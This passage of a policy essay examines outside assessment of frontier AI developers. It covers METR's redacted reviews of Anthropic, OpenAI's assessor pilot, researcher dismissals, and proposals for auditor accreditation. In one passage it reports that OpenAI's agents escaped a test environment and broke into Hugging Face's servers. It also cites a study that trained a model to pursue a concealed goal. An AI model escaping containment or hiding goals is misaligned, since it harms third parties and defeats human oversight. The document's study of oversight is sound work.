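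To write the reviews, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the public could not see. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. But METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material. Few people other than an inside reviewer can tell readers whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing, so every review of this kind should include that judgement.

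On 20 October METR published another review, this time of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

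METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and Anthropic let it say so publicly.

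That is good evidence that a veto doesn't always produce a lenient report, though it would be stronger if readers could be sure that Anthropic had never blocked a review.

### The evidence removed in November 2026

METR had much more access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting on 12 August, and worked roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

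METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the report that METR published, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is plausible, because evidence of how one company got faster could help its rivals do the same. The evidence most useful to the public on this question is therefore also among the most valuable to competitors, and a contract with broader publication rights would only partly solve the problem.

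Readers can still examine some of the reasoning because METR published several calculations. These calculations use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
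| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's final range is almost as wide as the range from the benchmark calculations alone. The private evidence therefore seems to have barely narrowed the uncertainty about speed, which fits METR's comment that much of it had several plausible interpretations. That evidence may matter more for METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Benchmark scores show how fast models improved but not why, so outsiders have much less evidence for judging that estimate.

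In its summary, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and was much less certain than this suggests.

On the same day, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information here too, but METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers can learn roughly what kind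 of evidence is missing.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, doubts that private evidence can support much yet. She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is young. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She thinks developing safety standards requires public evidence and not just opaque judgement.

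Her argument explains why a redaction matters more here than in financial auditing. An accountant's working papers are also private, but investors know which standards the accountant had to apply. METR has to work out its methods as it goes, so outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether another competent team would have reached the same conclusion. Still, without METR's redacted assessment, they would probably have had only Anthropic's own account, with no outsider to challenge it.

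### What a redaction notice tells readers

Apollo Research uses the term *meta-transparency* for its right to describe the limits on its own work. An assessor with this right could tell readers, for example, that a company had refused it access to a system, without revealing anything about how the system works. Similarly, METR has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

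The right to mention redactions is also useful when a report contains no warning. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a company has removed important evidence from a report. If the contract forbids the assessor to mention redactions, the absence of a warning doesn't change that estimate. But if the assessor may mention important redactions and does so 90% of the time, the chance that a report without a warning is missing important evidence falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. Readers can conclude this only if they know the assessor has the right, so the terms of the contract should be public.

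A notice that the company removed nothing important shows that the published reasoning is close to the assessor's real reasoning, but readers can't tell from it what evidence the company never showed the assessor. The October review of Anthropic's report had no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only one document.

When an assessor discloses that most of the key evidence is missing, as METR did in its November notice, readers should treat the conclusion as expert testimony. It may well be right, but they can't check the argument, so they have to judge the conclusion by the assessor's record and independence. A long list of redactions doesn't in itself show that a company has behaved badly, and ranking assessments by how little was redacted would favor the shallowest ones. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, which it could have vetoed. It cut a great deal from the November assessment,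 over which it had less power, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth protecting.

Being open about redactions has limits. METR says some of the November redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo and the other assessors inside OpenAI could publish similar tables.

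### Anthropic's terms beside OpenAI's

Anthropic announced its new terms for METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November. A dash in the table means unknown.

| | METR at Anthropic | The pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff admitted | Six METR employees | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce; OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Dario Amodei's September pledge | A first phase |
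| Scope | Internal tools and systems, almost as widely as Anthropic's own risk team | Agreed with each assessor |
| Veto | None | None; assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information |
| Delay | — | OpenAI can request one |
| Staff interviews | About fifteen in the assessment that ended in October | — |
| Disputes over redactions | — | — |

The two companies' rules on publication look similar, so the main difference is in scope. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes METR's access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over publication, which is an improvement on the terms of METR's earlier review. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents this to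 French readers as the main news.

It is less clear how much Anthropic can redact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can remove certain sensitive findings. In its November notice, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which could cover almost everything an inside assessor learns. That assessment began two months before the announcement, so Anthropic may apply a narrower rule to later ones. METR's next few reports should show whether it does.

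Anthropic works with two other evaluators: SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a business partnership to bring Claude to large companies, so the public needs to know how Anthropic applies that rule to Accenture.

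Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has made the sensible point that access is only part of what matters. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Redaction makes tests hard to repeat, since nobody can repeat an analysis without the data.

Critics say that OpenAI's pilot falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Suppose an assessor is examining how OpenAI monitors its AI agents and notices a worrying change in how the company trains them. An assessor with an employee's access could investigate the same afternoon, but one limited to an agreed scope may first have to ask OpenAI for permission, which warns the company and gives it a chance to refuse.

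OpenAI says this is only a first phase. It has also let in four organisations with different skills, whereas Anthropic has announced employee-like access only for METR. Four assessors are less likely to share a blind spot, and OpenAI would find it harder to discredit all of them. Security is another reason to start small, since each new person with broad access could leak something by accident. These are reasonable grounds for a pilot, but the pilot is still not what Altman promised. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a date for the next phase and the access it will include.

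METR and Anthropic also need a fair way to settle disputes over redactions. If Anthropic has a right to redact, it can remove a passage it insists is confidential, even if METR believes the passage is merely embarrassing. METR can then tell readers that something is missing, but not what. A neutral arbitrator bound by the same confidentiality agreement, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could read the passage and decide. The arbitrator would need to rule quickly, because a finding about a new model loses much of its value within a few months.

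### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inside access also depends on employees willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one case involved METR.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed.

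OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was or who had received it. CBS News also attributed the accusation to the company in its headline, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

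The researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and posted it publicly. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details. He said talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

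Neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell which account is right. Korbak may have broken a legitimate rule while doing his job, for example by sharing a document that went beyond what OpenAI had agreed to show METR. OpenAI may also have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked what METR had learned.

The effect on assessors could be much the same either way. An engineer who knows that a colleague lost his job over his dealings with METR has a reason to give its staff short, safe answers, or to ask a lawyer to sit in. An assessor could then have access to all of the company's systems and still miss a warning that an employee would once have shared informally.

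OpenAI could reduce this risk without giving up its right to protect secrets. It could publish rules on what staff may tell an embedded assessor and presume that any good-faith disclosure to an approved assessor is allowed. Assessors normally work under confidentiality agreements, so telling them something is very different from telling a newspaper. The company could still discipline an employee who deliberately bypassed the rules.

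OpenAI continued to work with METR after the dismissals. On 22 October METR published the results of a separate three-week project inside the company, and in November OpenAI included METR in the pilot.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors in the pledge that Gyges quotes. He said they would verify that companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them.

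Examiners at the largest American banks have desks there, read internal documents and meet managers regularly, much as METR's staff can at Anthropic. The daily work may well be similar, but METR lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have when the two sides disagree. A national bank in the United States can't refuse an examination or choose a friendlier examiner. Examiners can question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it and remove its executives.

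METR can ask Anthropic for a document, but it has no legal power to compel an answer. It can't order the company to delay a model, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, as Gyges objected in September. The assessors at OpenAI are in the same position.

METR can publish its findings, an advantage that bank examiners lack. American regulators keep their examination reports and ratings of individual banks confidential, and a bank may not normally reveal its own rating. Depositors have to trust that the regulator will act on what it finds. METR can't act on its findings, but it can tell the public. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the Hugging Face incident to the US Senate in September 2026. Because publication is the only real pressure METR can put on a company, granting a redaction right is a more serious concession for METR than for an examiner.

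Banking also shows that legal powers don't help if examiners hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. An examiner who spends years in the same building as a bank's managers can come to see problems from the managers' side, even with legal powers over the bank. METR's staff face the same pressure and have no such powers.

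A law could give assessors some of an examiner's powers without turning them into a government agency. It could require frontier developers to admit a qualified assessor, forbid developers from dismissing an assessor because of its findings, and protect employees who answer an assessor's questions. It could also let a court or regulator settle disputes over redactions. Without such a law, if Anthropic refused METR an important document, METR's strongest response would be to say so in its next report.

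## Standards and accreditation for assessors

METR can tell the public when Anthropic withholds evidence, but no official body is responsible for publicly reporting poor work by METR. Since 2025 several groups, including AI companies and assessors themselves, have written guidance for assessors, but none of it has legal force.

### Guidance from companies, assessors and governments

The first guidance came from the industry itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how leading developers use outside assessors, and presents this as current practice "rather than prescribed standards". The Forum wants assessors to have expertise in the risk they are testing, rigorous methods and strict procedures for protecting confidential data. It is much vaguer about independence, saying that assessors should exercise independent judgement but setting no rules on fees,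 shares or jobs. It would even let a company's own staff do some of the open-ended testing if they were sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

The Forum would also give assessors only "the minimum information necessary". That reduces the risk of leaks, but assessors often can't know in advance which information will matter. The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents assessors, instead asks in its open letter for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

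The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the group. Under AEF-1, the company being assessed must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman found gaps in AEF-1's questions about jobs and family, and another in its rule on control, which covers the company under assessment but not that company's rivals. OpenAI could therefore control an assessor of Anthropic without breaking the rule, although the assessor would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. He also objects that the standard lets an assessor's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does nothing about assessors who soften a report in the hope of being invited back. No checklist could fully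 solve the last problem, but a few more questions would solve the other two.

Evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum says that conditions like those in the standard should be "codified, and enforced". It names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Staff from all three helped to write the standard, judging by the list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A harder test of the standard will come when an organisation that didn't help to write it has to admit to falling short.

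Contracts are currently the nearest thing to enforcement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that agreements between evaluators and developers cover conflicts of interest and legal protection, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to one developer. But only the evaluator and the developer can enforce their contract, and neither has much reason to complain about a bias that benefits both.

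OpenAI added its own playbook for third-party evaluations in May 2026. A developer's guidance can help assessors prepare to work with that developer, but OpenAI should not set the standard by which others judge it.

In July 2026, nine countries and the EU published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which gives practical advice on evaluator competence. It says evaluators should first decide why they are running a test and define exactly what it measures. They should check that the questions aren't too easy and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. They should also try to get the model's best performance, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. If software grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its scores with human judgements.

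The advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science applies only to automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. The document also has no section on evaluators' qualifications or independence, so an assessor could follow all of it while owning shares in the company that made the model.

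UK AISI summarises related advice published by some of the network's members. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about evaluations, except for details that would help someone misuse a model or let developers train on the test. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to start by asking whether a result would affect anyone's decision.

### Four levels of assurance

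Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan for what an auditor should see. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements at the lowest level, and should be able to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive at the highest.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
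|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing power; safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
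| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; all training data; any decision or process; relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; computer hardware; company sites, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The lower levels allow what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly and find it safe, while the company's engineers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. A change to the chatbot's filters or tools the following week could also make the finding out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and want audit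 conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

The rules on independence become stricter at each level. Auditors at level 1 need only make ordinary disclosures. Those at level 2 need accreditation, cooling-off periods and more than one source of revenue. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body must be able to read the full report and inspect how the audit was done. Level 4 would probably need governments to take part, partly because auditors might have to see classified information.

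Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by mid-year. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of level 2, such as staff interviews, but it covered the speed of the company's research rather than its safety practices as a whole. Nobody had accredited METR, so the assessment could not have met the definition of level 2 regardless of its quality.

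Level 1 audits of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million in total. The cost is unlikely to stop the developers, since it is very little compared with what they spend on computing power, but it would be a large expense for an assessor that doesn't accept their money.

Under the plan, an auditor should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, much as financial auditors qualify or withhold their opinion when a client denies them evidence. This gives auditors some leverage, because a company that refuses could no longer expect a clean report.

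### Who would accredit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose two kinds of check on auditors. Assessors and others in the field would first set up an accreditation programme, with tiers and specialist endorsements. An organisation might, for instance, qualify to test biological risks but not corporate governance. Policymakers would also create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could punish bad work by revoking accreditation. It would write its own standards, but the government would have to approve them.

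Many of the authors worked for organisations that would benefit if every developer had to use an accredited auditor. Of the 48, eight were at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or SaferAI, one was at UL Solutions, which certifies products, and five were at AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits. Such a rule would give established assessors more work, and a demanding accreditation test would protect them from new competitors.

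The paper also contains proposals that would hurt those organisations. Auditors would have to diversify their revenue and observe cooling-off periods, and they could lose their accreditation. These demands make it less likely that the aim is easy business. A more serious concern is that the same small group is writing most of the rules. Four of the first seven authors listed on AEF-1 also worked on the paper by Brundage and colleagues. People outside that group should design the accreditation test, or at least have enough seats on the committee to block it.

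The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to both accredit and fund assessors. This would help small assessors that qualify for accreditation but can't afford to do the work. But an assessor in a dispute with the body could lose both its funding and its accreditation, which would make the body very powerful, so it would be safer to have two separate bodies.

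### What the law asks for

Unless somebody acts quickly, Illinois will require outside audits before any of these plans is in place. SB 315, which the state adopted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers other state and federal bills, along with executive actions and industry proposals.

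A law that requires developers to hire an independent auditor is only as strong as its test of independence. If nobody vets the auditors, developers can shop for a lenient one, as bond issuers could with rating agencies. Illinois has until 2028 to prevent this, most obviously through accreditation.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are complying with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could cause large-scale harm must normally bring in "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential business information.

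The code lets a company do without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. The other is when the company has searched properly, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

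The second exception could matter a great deal while good assessors are scarce. A company that dislikes every applicant has a reason to find them all unqualified. A public list of accredited evaluators would make that much harder to justify. The EU's AI Office has begun to consider what such a list would require. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

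### How the United States inspects its accountants

One model for the "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Before then, American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt. This is a discouraging precedent for assessors of AI companies who hope to police themselves through a shared checklist.

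The PCAOB is a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it. Every year the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose a sample of audits, read the working papers, question the auditors and examine the firm's system for catching its own mistakes. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

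The inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, it fell from 26% to 20% over the same period.

An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right, and the board deliberately picks many audits that look risky, so these rates don't mean that four in ten sets of accounts are false. But inspectors still find serious faults in a fifth of the sampled audits at the biggest firms, even though accountants have professional exams, detailed standards and more than a century of practice. Assessors of AI companies have none of those advantages, so there is little reason to think their unexamined work is better.

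Inspection drove many small audit firms out of the market. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed. Their former clients moved to stricter auditors, who were more likely to warn that a company might not survive. This evidence suggests that the exits mostly benefited investors.

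The lesson may not carry over to AI. A small accounting firm does much the same work as a large one, so investors lose little when a weak one closes, but small AI assessors often look at things that the large ones ignore. The market for AI assessment is also far smaller. Accounting could lose 600 firms and still have plenty left, while the loss of three or four AI assessors might leave some developers with nobody suitable to hire.

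An oversight board can also be compromised. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. People move even more easily between AI companies, assessors and government institutes, because few people have the necessary skills. An AI board would need its own cooling-off periods from the start.

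Because there are few frontier developers, an AI board could inspect every audit instead of a sample. But its statistics would mean very little, since one bad audit out of six would produce a failure rate of 17%. Its inspectors would also lack an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. They could easily check whether an auditor had conducted the interviews it claimed, but would find it much harder to decide whether those interviews and a few weeks of tests justified calling a model safe.

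### Small critics

The best argument for accreditation is that most people who rely on an assessment can't judge the assessor. A hospital buying an AI system doesn't have time to read METR's conflict policy or work out whether a benchmark is too easy. Academic titles are a poor substitute for those checks. Accreditation would also protect good assessors, because a company would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome report as the work of amateurs.

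Accreditation could harm people outside the system. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how access to models, legal protection and institutional standing already determine who can carry out assessments that matter. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, and evaluators from poorer countries are underrepresented. Both groups would be worse off if companies reserved access for accredited organisations.

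Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith safety research, but only if the researchers follow established best practices. That condition is reasonable for an auditor with a contract and a million-dollar budget, but a student who finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot may never have heard of those practices, and the public would still want to know about the flaw.

Some of the most useful scrutiny has come from people with no official role, such as Bak-Coleman and AI Lab Watch's Zach Stein-Perlman. They didn't need to meet the requirements for a level 2 auditor to do this work, and could not have met them.

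The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A certified company could tell a journalist or a court that accredited experts had already looked into the matter, even if those experts had examined a different model.

The law could avoid much of this harm by requiring accreditation only for audits that have legal consequences. Restaurants are assessed in roughly this way, since a health inspector needs official authority and a restaurant critic doesn't. An auditor under the Illinois law would then need a licence, while the Future of Life Institute could continue to publish grades without one. Legal protection for researchers should depend on whether they acted carefully and in good faith, not on membership of an approved organisation.

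### Keeping the methods current

Accounting also shows how slowly official standards can change. When the PCAOB started work in 2003, it adopted many of the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure. One of them, on how auditors check a company's figures directly with its banks and customers, dated from the early 1990s. The board didn't replace it until 2023.

AI assessors can't wait twenty years for standards, or even two. The government network's guidance, published the same month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, largely leaves out tests of AI agents. Fathom points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A standard that listed approved tests would soon reward assessors for running obsolete ones.

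An accreditation body should concentrate on things that change slowly: who pays the assessor, how the assessor protects secrets, whether it keeps records that another team could check, and what it does when its staff disagree. The body could let the assessor choose the tests and require a written justification for the choice.

An accreditation scheme would have to test assessors' competence, and a practical exam would probably work better than a list of qualifications. Marks and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, tried something close to such an exam in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

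An accreditation body could set applicants a similar problem, with a new hidden fault each time so that nobody could prepare for a particular one. To test organisations that judge company governance, it could hide a contradiction in a set of contracts and policies. A single exam would prove little, since a good team might be unlucky and the planted fault might be easier to find than a natural one. The fourth team's result suggests that markers should also distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of access, since an assessor can fail for either reason and accreditation can fix only a lack of skill.

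## How companies and governments respond to ratings

Outsiders can see how seriously others take an assessor by looking at whether companies choose to answer its questions and follow its advice, and whether officials, journalists and buyers choose to use its verdicts.

### Who answers the institute's survey

For every edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute has sent a survey to the companies it grades. Z.ai appears in the first two editions under its old name, Zhipu AI.

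| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | xAI, Zhipu AI | 33% |
| July 2025 | 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 43% |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 63% |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 56% |

The Future of Life Institute's first survey had 85 questions. According to the institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta replied only by pointing to material they had already published, and OpenAI decided not to support the project. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that OpenAI had changed its mind by the next edition. The latest survey has 35 questions, so it takes less work to answer.

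Five of the original six companies answered in each of the last two editions. The exception was Meta in the earlier edition and xAI in 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which joined the Index later, have never answered. The share of companies that answered fell in 2026 because the institute added Mistral.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies' growing participation in its survey "shows that they care" and that the survey was already affecting their internal discussions. Companies also have a simpler reason to answer, because answering is one of the Index's indicators. In December 2025, the institute listed ways for companies to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort", and its advice to Meta included completing the survey. Meta did, and its grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+, while xAI stopped answering and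 its grade fell from a C to a D.

The survey could explain much of Meta's rise but not all of xAI's fall. If reviewers weight the section's ten indicators equally, one indicator can change the section's score by at most 0.43 points, and xAI's score fell by more than 0.7.

Companies that answer one assessor often ignore another. Z.ai has answered every survey from the institute but did not reply when the Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted it in 2025. Anthropic answered the institute that year but left the Stanford team to write its transparency report. Wan and colleagues record some of the reasons companies gave for declining. One said its team was too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all have business customers. These choices seem to reflect what companies expect to gain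 or lose by responding more than a general respect for outside assessment.

The answers are still useful, whatever the motive. Google DeepMind, for example, gave the institute details of its whistleblower policy. But the institute has overstated the participation. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time", but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

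### Companies' replies to their grades

Most companies either ignore their grades in public or reply with general statements about safety. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025), a Reuters report, includes companies' responses to the December 2025 edition. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities", and OpenAI said it tested its models rigorously and shared its research. xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The other five companies did not respond. In the quoted replies, no company disputes a particular fact in the institute's evidence.

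Mistral made a more substantial complaint in July 2026. In AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, it said the Index's framework didn't suit its way of developing models. It told Axios that customers can download and modify its open-weight models to add the safety controls they need. It also saw a danger in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

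Mistral has a point about some of the criteria. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But a company can release open-weight models and still publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Mistral also did badly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where open-weight developers score higher on average. Its score was based on Mistral Medium 3, which is not open-weight, and it received none of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model.

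IBM has shown that a good rating can have commercial value. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the company's transparency score of 95 and says such credentials "back up the sales pitch". An earlier sponsored article in GovTech, *IBM’s Granite Model is One of the Most Transparent LLMs*, told government readers that IBM had scored 100% in several categories. IBM's overall score in 2024 was 64. Nemko Digital, part of a certification business, thinks IBM is competing on transparency because it does not claim to have better models than its rivals. Even the company that came first in the institute's ratings would find its C+ much harder to advertise.

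### How the press describes the institute

Most readers know only as much about the assessor as they read in the news. Kulp (2025) covered the December 2025 edition for Tech Brew in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, which Fortune republished. The table compares this article with three other reports.

| Report | Description of the institute | Description of the panel | Mention of campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
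| AFP, July 2026 | "AI safety think tank" | Researchers and governance experts | None |
| Axios, July 2026 | Long-standing advocate of aggressive action on catastrophic risk | Researchers and advocates, several of whom share its concerns | Yes, as a reason for caution |
| Kulp in Fortune, December 2025 | "AI safety watchdog" | Academics and governance experts | Yes, but not linked to the grades |
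| Kachwala for Reuters, December 2025 | Nonprofit that has raised concerns about AI | Independent experts | Only in general terms |

Only Axios told readers that the institute's views and those of its reviewers might affect the grades. Kulp mentioned the institute's statement against superintelligence and celebrity signatories such as Prince Harry, but did not say that the Index grades companies on whether they endorse the statement. Kachwala also reported the call for a ban, but did not say that the institute had organised it.

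AFP made a more basic mistake by placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, when Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The same article correctly put DeepSeek behind xAI, which was seventh. Companies have reason to worry about such errors, because many more people will read a news report than the institute's tables.

### Official and commercial use

There are few clear examples of governments using the ratings. The strongest claim comes from Wan and colleagues, who say that the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 2023, contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and to a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. They helped to create the Index, so they have an interest in showing its influence. Legislators could also have used its list of things worth disclosing without relying on any company's score.

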